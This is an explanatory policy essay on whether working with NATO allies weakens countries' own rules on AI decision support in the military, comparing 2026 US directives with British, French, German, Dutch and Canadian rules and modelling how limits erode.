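# Does Working with Allies Weaken a Country's Own Limits on Military AI Advice?

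## National limits, shared systems and how one could weaken the other

AI decision support is software, including language models, that sorts information, assesses situations or proposes actions for a person who makes the decision. Armed forces use it to help commanders, and governments can use it to advise ministers. A national limit is a state's rule on its own use of this software. States that set limits also plan, fight and share intelligence with allies, who may permit what those limits forbid. The question is whether this cooperation weakens the limits.

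In a hypothetical case, a state requires two analysts to check any AI-written warning before ministers see it. An ally with no such rule sends a warning that a hostile neighbour will move troops across the border within hours. The ally's language model wrote it from intercepted messages and satellite images. The analysts can read the text, but they cannot see the intercepts and do not know how the model weighed them. Ministers may learn of the attack too late if the analysts hold the warning until they are satisfied, but passing it on before then makes the check a formality.

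Ministers in NATO can face decisions of this kind at short notice. Under Article 4 of the alliance's founding treaty, any member that sees a threat to its security can ask for talks in the North Atlantic Council, NATO's main political body. NATO's *The consultation process and Article 4* records nine such requests between 1949 and September 2025. Estonia made the last one after three Russian fighter jets entered its airspace on 19 September 2025, and the Council met four days later. Four days is enough time for two analysts to check a warning, but a few hours may not be.

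### What the software does and how a state can limit it

In intelligence analysis, decision-support systems sort through more material than people could read and pick out what looks important. *Artificial Intelligence in Command and Control* (Trabucco and Larsen, 2025), a study for the University of Copenhagen's Centre for Military Studies, describes platforms in Ukraine that turn sensor and signal data into suggested targets and supply forecasts. It also describes two Israeli systems. Gospel combines drone, satellite and other sensor data to speed up targeting decisions, and Lavender looks for patterns of behaviour that may mark someone as a combatant. The output at this level is a claim about the world, for example that a certain truck carries a missile launcher.

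In military planning, a headquarters staff takes an objective that its government has set and proposes which units should go where, in what order and with what supplies. Software can draft options for such a plan and revise them as reports come in. Trabucco and Larsen see a shift from AI inside single weapons to AI in the planning and command of whole operations.

Advice to ministers is furthest from the raw data. A minister might get a one-page warning or a short list of options that a model drafted from reports other software had already sorted. A mistake made three steps earlier, by an analyst or a model, is hard to spot on that page.

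States have reasons to be careful at every level. Trabucco and Larsen point to commercial models whose reasoning users cannot inspect, enemies who may tamper with the data, and automation bias, the tendency to accept whatever a machine proposes. They add that the volume of data may overwhelm the people meant to oversee it. Their example of an early failure involved two allies. In Iraq in 2003, the software of an American Patriot air defence system mistook a manoeuvring British Tornado jet for a missile attack, and the aircraft was lost. The Patriot is a weapon, but advisory software can also misread sensor data.

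A state can limit military AI advice in several ways. It can ban a use outright, for instance by forbidding language models to recommend to ministers whether to go to war. It can require a human check, like the two analysts in the invented case, or a test before use. Trabucco and Larsen advise the Danish armed forces to evaluate new AI command systems against the European Union's assessment list for trustworthy AI. This evaluation would become a national limit only if Denmark made it binding. A state can also restrict the data that goes into a system without restricting the software itself. Trabucco and Larsen want the Danish government to examine whether the country's defence law needs amending so that decision support can draw on civilian data.

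### How NATO decides and who commands

Authority over military AI rests mostly with national governments, as Trabucco and Larsen note, so NATO can set a shared rule only if its members agree to one. NATO takes all its decisions by consensus. Neither the Council nor any committee below it votes, and members consult until they have a text that all of them can accept. *To Protect the Pledge*, an article from Columbia University's *Journal of International Affairs*, describes the silence procedure, under which allies can consent without saying yes, because a proposal passes if none of them raises a concern within a set time. The treaty mentions neither consensus nor the silence procedure. FOI (2024), the Swedish defence research agency, calls consensus a set of practices that became part of NATO's culture, and recalls that some US senators proposed abolishing it in 2003 after the allies fell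 out over Iraq.

The rule lets any ally block a common AI policy that it finds too strict or too loose. The policies that pass tend to be general, like the six principles for responsible use of AI that the allies adopted in 2021. *Calibrating NATO's Vision of AI-Enabled Decision Support*, a commentary by Ian Reynolds and Yasir Atalan for the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the alliance has no mechanism to enforce AI standards.

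NATO runs its operations through standing headquarters at the strategic, operational and tactical levels, under the Supreme Allied Commander Europe. NATO (2026) announced in February that Europeans would come to lead all three Joint Force Commands, which direct operations in a crisis. The United States will lead the three commands for air, land and sea forces and keep the post of Supreme Allied Commander Europe. The changes will take several years.

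NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Conduct of Operations* explains that each government transfers authority over its units to these commanders on its own conditions, such as the units' function, the period and the place. An allied commander with "operational command" can use the units anywhere in the assigned area, while one with the narrower "operational control" can use them only within the plan that the Council approved. In both cases the troops stay under the full command of the state that sent them. Every soldier in a multinational force is therefore in two chains of command, one to the allied headquarters and one to the national capital, according to *AJP-01*, NATO's senior doctrine.

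A national caveat is a restriction that a state, through its own chain of command, places on what its forces may do under allied command. Some NATO members, for example, do not let their soldiers use deadly force to protect property. NATO accepts that states will issue caveats and asks them to tell commanders early, because a caveat may change how a commander carries out a mission. A state could limit AI advice in the same way, for example by telling the allied commander that its artillery will not fire on an AI-suggested target until an analyst has checked it. That caveat would restrict the state's own artillery but would give the state no say over the software that the commander's staff used to write the rest of the plan.

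Some operations have a lead nation, a country that leads the whole operation or takes responsibility for a central part of it. According to NATO, the lead nation might supply the command element and a large share of the forces. The *MIWG Report*, an older study of coalition planning, says the lead nation is responsible for at least the overall command framework, and its model places the multinational planning cell inside the lead nation's planning system. Under that model, visiting officers use the lead nation's planning procedures, and today they would probably use its software as well.

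### Where the pressure could come from

Allies accept these arrangements for interoperability, the ability of their forces to act together. Interoperability depends on equipment, procedures and people, and a state can fall short in any of them. A national limit may reduce it even when the limit is sensible. Shared software, command and intelligence can turn that loss into pressure to relax the limit.

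Shared software gives every user the same functions. NATO bought such a system, MSS NATO, from the American company Palantir in March 2025. A state that forbids one of the functions has to switch it off for its own officers or trust them not to use it, while officers from other states continue to use it. Trabucco and Larsen count continuous updating among the main benefits of software-based systems, but updates create a difficulty for states that test software before use, because a test covers only the version tested.

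Allies can work together while keeping separate systems. Posey and Stenzel (2024), in *Technology and Trust*, describe a NATO scheme called Federated Mission Networking, in which each country keeps its own networks and connects them using agreed standards. They also discuss the American plan for a single web of sensors, commanders and weapons, which Washington renamed in 2023 to reflect the inclusion of allies. They write that national caveats will keep some data out of a shared cloud, so programmers will have to build gates for it. They accept this but say it makes operations less effective. Allies are likely to complain to a country that withholds data in this way.

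Shared command can put time pressure on a country's own limits. Suppose a headquarters gets AI-drafted options in minutes, but one contingent's national rules require a day of checking. The commander can wait or give the job to another contingent. The slower state can come under pressure to change its rule even if no one asks it to, because its officers see important tasks go to other contingents and report this to their capital.

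With shared intelligence, the obstacle is usually secrecy. Services exchange reports under originator control, a rule that lets the supplying state decide who may see a report and how it may be used. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, in *Surveillance by intelligence services*, calls it the dominant principle of international intelligence cooperation and a core element of the trust behind it. The agency found that services also use the rule to withhold foreign material from oversight bodies, and that most parliamentary committees in the EU had no access to such material. In the invented case, if the two analysts wanted an outside laboratory to examine how the ally's model reached its conclusion, they would need the ally's permission even to show the laboratory the warning.

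### How a limit weakens, and how to tell why

Erosion here means the weakening of a national limit, which can be repealed, left unenforced or bypassed. The invented case could end in any of these ways, depending on what the government does and how it worded the rule.

Repeal happens when the government changes the rule, for example by exempting warnings from allies. If the rule is public, this is the easiest form of weakening to observe, because there is an old text and a new one, with a date and usually a stated reason. A partial exemption also counts, even if ministers present it as a clarification.

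Under non-enforcement, the rule still covers the ally's warning, but officials stop applying it. They may skip the check, grant one waiver after another, or have the analysts sign without reading. The evidence would be in waiver records, staffing, or the time between a warning's arrival and the second signature, not in the text of the rule. If two analysts clear forty warnings in an hour, they are not checking them. Outsiders rarely see such records, so a lack of reported cases is weak evidence that the rule is being enforced.

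In bypass, a state keeps its limit at home but uses the results when a partner does what the limit forbids. If the two-analyst rule applies only to the state's own models, the ally's warning can go straight to ministers without breaking the rule. Signs of bypass would include a rising share of advice from partners' systems, or requests to a partner for work that the state's own staff may not do. The wording of the rule matters most here, because it determines whether passing on the unchecked warning is a breach or lawful.

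A state can write a rule against using allies to bypass its own limits. The EU agency's chapter *Oversight of international intelligence cooperation* describes a German law that required intelligence services to seek written agreements guaranteeing that the information they received had not been collected or processed contrary to the rule of law. Under a similar clause for AI, the state would ask the ally whether a model wrote a report and who checked it. The clause would still depend on the ally's honesty and willingness to answer quickly.

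A limit can also loosen for reasons that have little to do with allies. A government that fears an enemy may drop its checks because it believes the enemy's forces decide faster, and it might do so even without allies. Domestic politics can also loosen a limit, for example through a new defence minister or a budget cut that removes the second analyst. These causes can be hard to separate from the influence of allies, as the Danish proposal on civilian data shows. Trabucco and Larsen set out to advise Denmark on its own armed forces, but they also urge closer work with NATO allies on decision support. If Denmark did amend its law, observers could not tell from the amendment alone which concern had moved parliament.

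Where and when the rules loosen would help to separate the causes. If the pressure comes from allies, the rules should loosen first in joint headquarters and in the handling of allies' intelligence, while purely national uses stay strict. If the cause is fear of an enemy, they should loosen for all uses, and also in threatened countries outside the alliance. If the cause is domestic, the loosening should follow an election or a budget more closely than it follows a new shared system. The causes also reinforce each other, since a frightened government values its allies more and finds it harder to refuse them. A change that came soon after both a Russian incursion and the purchase of allied software would be poor evidence for any single explanation.

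There are four competing views of how cooperation affects national limits. The first is that fewer limits are better, because allies lose more by deciding slowly or separately than they risk by trusting the software. The second is that cooperation weakens limits and draws cautious states toward the practice of the least restrictive partner, the ally in a given operation whose rules permit the most. The third is that the alliance can maintain a common minimum, a set of safeguards that every member applies and can add to. The fourth is that each ally can keep its own limits in joint operations, much as states already keep their caveats.

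## The American case for fewer limits, and how other allies' rules differ

Cooperation can loosen a cautious ally's practice only if some allies permit more than others. The United States published its position in 2026, in a Pentagon strategy of 9 January and a presidential memorandum of 5 June. Both treat slow adoption of AI as a danger in itself. The United Kingdom, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Canada have published fewer rules, and most of those deal more with weapons than with advice.

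### The Pentagon strategy of January 2026

Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, signed a strategy directing the Pentagon, which has called itself the Department of War since 2025, to become an "AI-first" fighting force (Department of War, 2026). Decision support is a large part of the plan. The Agent Network project is meant to develop AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in several steps, for work ranging from planning campaigns to striking targets. Another project, GenAI.mil, gives the department's three million soldiers and civilians access to leading American models at every classification level.

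Hegseth wants models without suppliers' restrictions on lawful military use. He gave procurement officials 180 days, until 8 July, to write "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. Under such a contract, a company that sells the Pentagon a language model cannot forbid officers to rank targets with it if doing so is lawful. Unlawful uses remain unlawful, and the Pentagon can still restrict its own staff, but the clause removes a check from outside the chain of command. That check was the issue in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models.

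The strategy also requires arrangements with suppliers that let the department deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release. This will be a primary criterion in future purchases. The deadline could leave allies using different models even if they buy from the same company. Suppose a supplier releases a new model every two months and a cautious ally takes four months to test each one. The ally's officers would always be about two models behind the Americans, and the two staffs could get different answers to the same question.

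A "Barrier Removal Board" meets monthly and can waive any requirement that is not in statute. The areas where Hegseth says obstacles must be removed include testing, certification and the security approvals a system needs before it runs on a military network. The board could therefore waive a testing rule the Pentagon wrote for itself, but not one that Congress passed, such as section 1533 of the defence act for fiscal 2026. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA*, that section requires a standard framework for assessing the models the Pentagon uses, with scrutiny based on the risk of each use and a process for approving uses. LawAI, a legal research institute, noted that some of the act's first deadlines had passed by the time Congress was negotiating the next defence act.

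Hegseth justifies the hurry by claiming that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". AI researchers use "alignment" for how closely a system's behaviour matches what people want from it. The strategy does not define the word or estimate either risk, so the claim is a statement of priorities. In line with those priorities, project leaders must report how fast they deploy systems and how long each cycle of work takes, and officials must track how much staff use AI and how it affects missions. Tracking mission effects might reveal a bad recommendation, but the strategy does not require error rates.

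The public text mentions allies in one sentence, a promise to draw on their access, capabilities, investments and insights. It has no instructions for American officers whose partners may not use the same software in the same way.

### What Memorandum 11 removed and what it kept

Donald Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June. It covers the armed forces, the intelligence agencies and other departments with a national security role. It rescinds National Security Memorandum 25, the White House's *National Security Memorandum on AI*, together with "associated guidance". Joe Biden signed that memorandum in October 2024, and it set up frameworks for governing AI and for working on it with other countries.

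The guidance almost certainly includes a framework that the Biden administration issued on the same day, with a list of banned uses. One ban that bears directly on advice stopped agencies from circulating intelligence reports based solely on AI output unless they warned readers of this. In the invented case of the border warning, that rule would have required an American agency to tell the ally's two analysts that a model had produced the assessment. The public text of Memorandum 11 has no equivalent. An agency may still attach such a warning, and a later policy may require one, but the ally can no longer count on the old ban.

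The administration gave its reasons in a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, which called Biden's memorandum outdated and blamed it for ideological mandates and dependence on single suppliers. The new memorandum directs agencies to quickly bring in advanced models from several vendors and to make sure that no company can, without the government's approval, switch off or alter a system that troops rely on.

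Memorandum 11 still contains safeguards. Agencies must test and evaluate AI systems, which must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Commanders and heads of agencies remain accountable for protecting civil liberties. The memorandum forbids using AI for censorship, ideological bias or unlawful surveillance. It also orders training in what AI can and cannot do, and it gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard testing methods.

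None of this requires a person to check an AI recommendation before someone acts on it. The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and its results and to correct it when necessary. An agency could meet that definition by noticing a mistake afterwards and fixing the software. A national limit like the two-analyst rule is stricter because it holds back the advice until people have looked at it.

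Observers disagree about whether the memorandum makes AI governance more or less cautious. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees a more cautious administration and points to the testing clause and the ban on unlawful surveillance. EPIC (2026), in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI*, argues that the memorandum only "pays lip service" to rights. The two use different baselines. Klare compares the memorandum with Trump's own 2025 orders, which set out to remove regulation, and it is more careful than those orders. It has fewer specific bans than the Biden framework. Much also depends on documents that the memorandum orders others to write, including a classified annex and a new policy for governing AI in national security systems.

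The memorandum does little to help allies deal with differences in rules. It calls for interoperability across the "national security enterprise", which it defines as American departments and agencies. It also directs the intelligence services to study foreign AI technology, and foreign AI policies that threaten American security or competitiveness, and directs the Secretary of State to share findings with allies. It does not indicate whether an ally's own restrictions could count as such a threat.

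### Directive 3000.09 and its missing update

Trump also gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapon systems. The Pentagon first issued the directive in 2012 and last revised it in January 2023. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) explains that the directive makes senior officials responsible for overseeing how the department develops, buys, tests and uses autonomous weapons, with some exceptions. The department has disclosed little about which weapons it has reviewed under the directive.

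The directive mainly requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* notes that the phrase has no agreed definition. American diplomats said in 2016 that it was deliberately vague, because the right level depends on the weapon, the surroundings and the time available. The directive does not require operators to have constant control. It calls a weapon autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further human action, and semi-autonomous if it can engage only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected.

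These definitions leave out most advice. Suppose software ranks fifty buildings by how likely they are to be enemy headquarters, an officer picks the first, and a missile flies to the coordinates. The missile is not autonomous because the officer selected the target, even if the officer spent ten seconds on the choice and the software did all the other work. According to Just Security, it is unclear how the directive would classify AI agents that propose courses of action to a commander. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes to close this gap by treating the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. That would cover targeting advice but not a warning to ministers.

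The update was due on 3 September 2026. The public record does not make clear whether the Pentagon met that deadline or what any new version contains, so this section compares allies' rules with the 2023 text.

Congress may settle part of this by law. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence act for fiscal 2027 by 18 votes to 9, and Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that it includes an amendment by Senator Mark Kelly to write the 2023 directive into law. According to Liang (2026) in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, systems would have to let people supervise them and intervene, and keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. The Pentagon would have to record failures and near misses. The draft also urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology, so the senators do not see these rules as a reason to use less AI.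 The House committee's version is shorter and leaves more to the Pentagon. In late October the Center for American Progress, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, was still urging Congress to put strong safeguards into the final act.

### The case for fewer limits

Supporters of fewer limits can point to the rules armed forces already have. The law of armed conflict requires commanders to distinguish fighters from civilians and to take feasible precautions, whatever tools they use. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Pentagon official said that a human is always "in the loop" for critical operational decisions and that responsibility lies with the operator and the chain of command. An officer who strikes a hospital on a bad tip has to answer for it whether the tip came from an informant or a language model. On this view, a special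 rule for AI adds paperwork without adding responsibility. It may even weaken responsibility if officers come to think that a completed checklist excuses a poor decision.

The case for fewer limits also rests on the claim that delay can cost lives. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls leading an American Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in August 2009, twenty hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts indicated the enemy was closing in. Snipers reported movement and a machine-gun team confirmed it, so Ramos authorised them to fire. They hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos thinks AI that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome.

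Several people had checked the target in that case, and all made the same mistake. If a tool that could have caught it had been waiting for approval, the delay would have done harm that no testing report would record. The same reasoning supports the 30-day deadline. If a new model makes fewer mistakes than the old one, each extra month of testing keeps the more error-prone model in use for another month. Senator Mike Rounds told NOTUS that an AI policy may be out of date six months after it is written, and that the United States must be able to respond to what its adversaries introduce.

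In an alliance, one member's delay can hold up all the others. Suppose a strike on a mobile missile launcher needs a drone from one country, artillery from a second and permission to use an airfield from a third. Two governments approve the AI-drafted plan within five minutes, but the third has a rule that takes an hour to follow, and the launcher will move in twenty minutes. The launcher gets away and may fire on the troops of all three. This argument about allies follows from the January strategy's premise that "speed wins", though the strategy does not make it explicitly.

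### Objections and replies

One objection is that law and command can settle who is responsible for a decision without improving the advice behind it. NOTUS reports that American forces mistakenly struck a girls' school early in the 2026 war with Iran. The school had been labelled a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data, and American forces were using AI to help identify targets at the time. Investigators can later find out who approved the strike, but only a check beforehand could have corrected the label.

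The Pentagon could reply that old data misled targeting staffs long before language models existed, and that the remedy is better data. The reports do not establish that AI caused the mistake, but they do show how much work checking involves. Claude reportedly helped to orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of that war. If each target had needed an hour of an analyst's time, the checks would have taken 125 analysts working eight-hour shifts. The United States could probably find that many analysts, but a small ally could not. The conflict between speed and checking is therefore partly a staffing problem, and a government can ease it by hiring and training analysts as well as by dropping the check.

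The argument from existing rules is also weaker for advice than for weapons. Directive 3000.09 mostly leaves advice out, and lawyers disagree about how much checking the duty to take precautions requires when a machine has already sorted the evidence. "Any lawful use" therefore permits a great deal, because few laws address AI advice. Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official who oversaw the directive's 2023 revision, told NOTUS that he was not very worried about the update because he trusts the military to value reliable weapons. But he thought it would be useful for Congress to put the human role in decisions about force into law. The Senate draft would partly do this for advice too. It would forbid the military to plan attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment", though it does not define such judgment.

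Hegseth's claim about speed also treats two kinds of delay as one. Testing before use delays each version of the software once and can be done in peacetime, while a human check adds delay every time someone uses the software, including in a crisis. A state could test for months and still let its officers act on the advice in seconds. With monthly updates, testing would become a permanent delay if every update needed a full test, but a state could run a short test on each update and save the full one for major changes. This would still require testers, and Liang reports that the Pentagon's budget request would cut its operational testing office by two-thirds.

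Ramos also makes a distinction that the January strategy does not. He wants AI to inform lethal decisions in ground combat but opposes letting it make them, because soldiers there must judge intentions that sensors cannot measure. A child crouching by a road, for example, may be playing, hurt or planting a bomb. Ramos's own mistake shows that human judgment also fails, so he argues for giving soldiers better advice while leaving the decision to a person.

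An ally's extra check can also protect its partners. If the third government in the missile example had found that the "launcher" was a fuel truck, the hour it spent checking would have kept all three from a bad strike. Supporters of speed can answer that checks help only if they catch enough errors to make up for the targets that escape. No government has published figures that would settle this, and the answer is probably different for a fleeting target than for a plan that a staff has a week to write. The case for fewer limits is strongest for buying and updating software and for advice whose mistakes are easy to reverse, and weakest for decisions that cannot be undone and leave time for a check.

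### What five other allies require

The United Kingdom has the most detailed public rules of the five. JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence's directive on dependable AI, was published in November 2024 and covers AI across defence, including decision support and language models as well as weapons. Project teams must assess ethical risks, define the roles of people and software, test the system before use and monitor it afterwards. Riskier uses need approval from more senior officials. JSP 936 does not prescribe one human check for every AI output. For weapons that identify, select and attack targets, a 2022 British policy requires "context-appropriate human involvement", a standard about as flexible as the American one.

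In 2019 Florence Parly, then France's armed forces minister, said the country would not leave life-and-death decisions to a fully autonomous machine. She named respect for international law, sufficient human control and the responsibility of commanders as its principles. In 2021 the ministry's ethics committee, which only advises, also rejected fully autonomous lethal weapons but accepted partly autonomous ones under conditions. France has no well-known public counterpart to JSP 936 that sets out how its forces must test an AI planning tool or check what it proposes.

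Germany's public position also centres on weapons. Its 2021 coalition agreement rejected lethal autonomous weapons wholly outside human control. A 2019 position paper from the army's development office discusses AI in land forces, including its use in command, but it is a concept paper and is not binding. The Dutch government has also rejected autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. Its defence ministry's data science and AI strategy for 2023 to 2027 sets goals for the ministry but leaves open which advice a Dutch commander may act on.

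Canada's defence department and armed forces published an AI strategy in 2024 that includes work on ethics, safety and trust. Since 2017, Canada has promised in its defence policy to keep appropriate human involvement in the use of lethal force. The federal government has binding rules on automated decisions, but they exempt national security systems. The government's guide to generative AI gives civil servants general advice and was not written for military operations.

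| Country | Required human check | Testing before use | Banned uses | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" over force; no general check on advice | Memorandum 11 requires it; a Pentagon board can waive rules that are not in statute | Censorship, ideological bias, unlawful surveillance | Latest models within 30 days of release |
| United Kingdom | Context-appropriate involvement in weapons; teams define the human role in other systems | JSP 936 requires it | No public list for advice | JSP 936 applies, with no separate rule for advice to ministers |
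| France | Sufficient human control, as a principle | No detailed public rule for advice | Fully autonomous lethal weapons | No known public rule for operations |
| Germany | Human control over lethal weapons | No detailed public rule for advice | Lethal weapons wholly outside human control | No known public rule for operations |
| Netherlands | Meaningful human control over weapons | No detailed public rule for advice | Weapons beyond meaningful human control | No known public rule for operations |
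| Canada | Appropriate human involvement in lethal force | No detailed public rule for advice | No public list for advice | General federal guidance only |

The allied texts date from 2017 to 2024, and ministries may have changed internal orders since. A missing public rule does not show whether a country is permissive or cautious, because its forces may have strict classified instructions or none. The least restrictive partner in an operation could be a European state with no written rules on AI advice, while the American forces next to it follow a testing procedure.

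Two wider bodies of law have limited bearing on military AI advice. The European Union's AI Act binds France, Germany and the Netherlands, but it exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. All five allies are parties to a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions that requires states to review the legality of new weapons and methods of warfare. The United States is not a party but conducts its own reviews. The protocol's review duty may cover targeting software but probably not a model that drafts briefings for ministers.

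### How wide the gap is

A 24 November brief from the International Centre for Defence and Security in Estonia (ICDS, 2026) concluded that American and European policies have diverged. Before Trump's second term, allies on both sides of the Atlantic had begun to agree on principles for responsible military AI. European governments assumed that the United States would follow these principles and that the AI-enabled weapons they bought from it would comply. According to the brief, the United States now prioritizes speed and rejects regulatory constraints, while Europeans focus on making AI safe, transparent and accountable. The brief also says that the United States has abandoned many of the concerns behind NATO's AI strategy.

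The January strategy supports this reading, especially the waiver board and the claim about imperfect alignment. Memorandum 11 supports it less well, since it still requires testing and accountability. The evidence for a stricter European approach consists mainly of principles. Only the British have published a detailed procedure that a project team could follow or break. ICDS also wants European allies to deploy military AI faster and to develop advanced models of their own, so the two sides agree on using it.

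Governments differ most clearly in how they treat testing and delay. In the United States, an official who wants to keep an internal test may have to defend it before a board whose purpose is to remove barriers. A British project team has to complete its tests and get the approval required for the project's level of risk. The difference in required human checks is smaller, because the American and British standards both vary with the circumstances. The public rules on language models that advise ministers contain too little detail to rank the allies.

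### Human control over nuclear weapons

The United States, Britain and France made an unusually specific promise about nuclear weapons in a joint paper for the 2022 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. They promised to keep humans in control of, and involved in, all actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use. The word "informing" extends the promise to advice, so it covers an AI system used to warn a president of incoming missiles, even if the president alone decides how to respond. Britain repeated part of the promise in its Defence AI Strategy that year, which says humans will keep political control of its nuclear weapons whatever AI its strategic systems use.

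The public text of Memorandum 11 does not mention nuclear weapons. The memorandum does not withdraw the 2022 promise, and the United States, Britain and France are not known to have withdrawn it either. But the Biden framework had turned the promise into an instruction that forbade American agencies to remove humans from actions critical to informing or executing a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. If that framework was revoked along with the rest of the "associated guidance", so was the instruction. The classified annex or a Pentagon order may contain a replacement.

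American law still sets some limits. In the defence act for fiscal 2025, Congress declared it national policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a president's nuclear decisions. A presidential memorandum cannot repeal that. The Senate's draft for fiscal 2027 would go further and ban the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Liang notes that the draft omits a ban on AI in nuclear targeting, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill.

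The Senate draft would control the launch decision more firmly than the 2022 promise, because it would be law, but it would restrict AI advice less. An AI system could still assess an incoming attack or draft a list of targets for the president, as long as a person decided whether to launch. Britain and France could object that this falls short of the human involvement in "informing" such decisions that all three governments promised. But that promise is only a political commitment, and it contains no procedure for checking whether an ally has kept it.

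## The view that working together lowers national limits

The gap between American and European rules would matter less if each country planned and fought alone. The argument that cooperation lowers national limits has four premises:

1. An ally whose rules do not fit its partners' rules loses access to intelligence, software or planning, or loses influence over what the coalition does.
2. This cost grows with the share of the coalition that works under looser rules.
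3. Some allies value their limits less than the access or influence they lose by keeping them.
4. Each ally that gives way increases the share working under looser rules, which raises the cost for the rest.

If all four are true, one ally's concession can lead to another's. For example, while most partners have checks similar to the two-analyst rule, a joint headquarters has to allow time for them. Once most partners drop theirs, the headquarters can set a faster timetable, and the one state that still uses two analysts delays everyone else.

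### A worked example

The numbers in this example are hypothetical. Suppose the burden of keeping a limit is 10 times the share of the coalition's military capability that works under looser rules. A lax partner holds 0.6 of the capability. Of the three stricter allies, A and B hold 0.15 each and C holds 0.10. On the same scale as the burden, A values its limit at 5, B at 7 and C at 12. An ally gives up its limit when the burden exceeds that value.

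| Ally | Share under looser rules | Cost of keeping the limit | Value of the limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 6 | 5 | Gives way |
| B | 0.75 | 7.5 | 7 | Gives way |
| C | 0.90 | 9 | 12 | Holds |

B loosens its limit only because A did. At the start, keeping the limit meant a loss of 6 for B, less than the 7 at which B valued it. C keeps its limit even though nine-tenths of the coalition now works under looser rules.

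If the multiplier is 8 instead of 10, A's burden from differing is 4.8, and A keeps its limit. The share under looser rules stays at 0.6, so B and C keep their limits too. A modest fall in the burden of differing can therefore stop the whole sequence. In this example, all three keep their limits if the multiplier is below about 8.3. A gives way above that level, B above 9.3, and C above 13.3.

Allies could reduce this burden through software design. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) suggests that they standardise the policy layer, the part of a system that holds the rules on who may do what and when a person must approve an action. Each ally could then run a different supplier's model behind the same interface. A strict ally could add a human check without disconnecting from its partners, although the check would still take time.

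It also matters when the loss from keeping a limit shrinks. Suppose A and B have already loosened their limits when the multiplier drops to 8. B would now lose 6 by restoring a limit it values at 7, for a net gain of 1. If B has reassigned its analysts and training new ones costs more than 1, it will leave its limit loosened. A will then do the same, because while B's limit stays loosened, A would lose 6 by restoring a limit it values at 5.

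The example also suggests that the largest partner determines whether limits loosen or tighten. If the only lax ally held 0.10 of the capability, the others would lose 1 by keeping a limit, and none would give it up. If the partner with 0.6 were strict, the pressure would be towards stricter limits, and a looser ally would lose 6 by continuing without the check. But the strict partner would have to impose that loss, for instance by refusing to act on unchecked warnings. A lax partner can exert pressure without refusing anything, because its speed makes the others look slow.

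A country's size can also give it control over technical standards. *NATO's digital arsenal*, a commentary from the European Council on Foreign Relations, argues that whoever defines the common standards will control how allies operate and upgrade their forces. It says Washington is likely to favour American standards and software. Small states can still gain influence through expertise, as Estonia did when it helped to shape NATO's cyber doctrine.

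### Research on regulatory competition

Scholars of trade have long debated a similar argument, the "race to the bottom", in which countries weaken environmental or consumer rules to keep their industries competitive. In *Trading Up* (1995), the political scientist David Vogel argued that trade can also strengthen such rules, which he called the "California effect" after the state's strict limits on car emissions. A carmaker that wants to sell in a large, strict market has to meet that market's rules. Once it has developed a cleaner car, it has less reason to oppose the same rules elsewhere, and may support them because they burden its competitors.

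Most research has not found a general race to the bottom. In *Dynamics of Regulatory Change*, Vogel and Kagan report that virtually all scholars who have examined the idea dispute it. The ten essays in their volume found that countries' rules often stayed different and that some became stricter.

The evidence for a race to the top is mixed too. *Does the 'California effect' operate across borders?* found that developing countries that export cars and parts to countries with stricter emission standards tend to have stricter standards. Fredriksson and Millimet (2002), in *Is there a 'California effect' in US environmental policymaking?*, studied what American states spent on reducing pollution from 1977 to 1994 and found that California had at best a minor influence. One possible reason for the difference is that exported cars have to meet the buyer's rules, while most spending on pollution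 control is for factories, which don't cross borders.

The leader can also change. In a brief for the Scholars Strategy Network, Vogel describes how the European Union replaced the United States as the main influence on health, safety and environmental rules, because it had become the largest market and had relatively strict rules. The leader on military AI could similarly change if Congress wrote stricter rules into law, or if Europeans came to supply most of the forces in NATO operations.

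### Where the comparison with trade fails

In the California effect, the large buyer is strict, but the largest buyer of military AI among the allies is the Pentagon, which wants contracts that permit "any lawful use". A supplier that makes one version for all its customers will probably design it for the Pentagon. Strict foreign buyers may still have some influence. An article in War on the Rocks argues that American companies need to satisfy allies' laws because allies buy "legally compliant systems", not innovation in the abstract. In a 2025 survey of 25 countries cited in the article, a median of 53 percent of adults trusted the EU to regulate AI and 37 percent trusted the United States. But the EU's AI Act exempts purely military systems, so a defence ministry that wants a stricter product has to write its demands into the contract.

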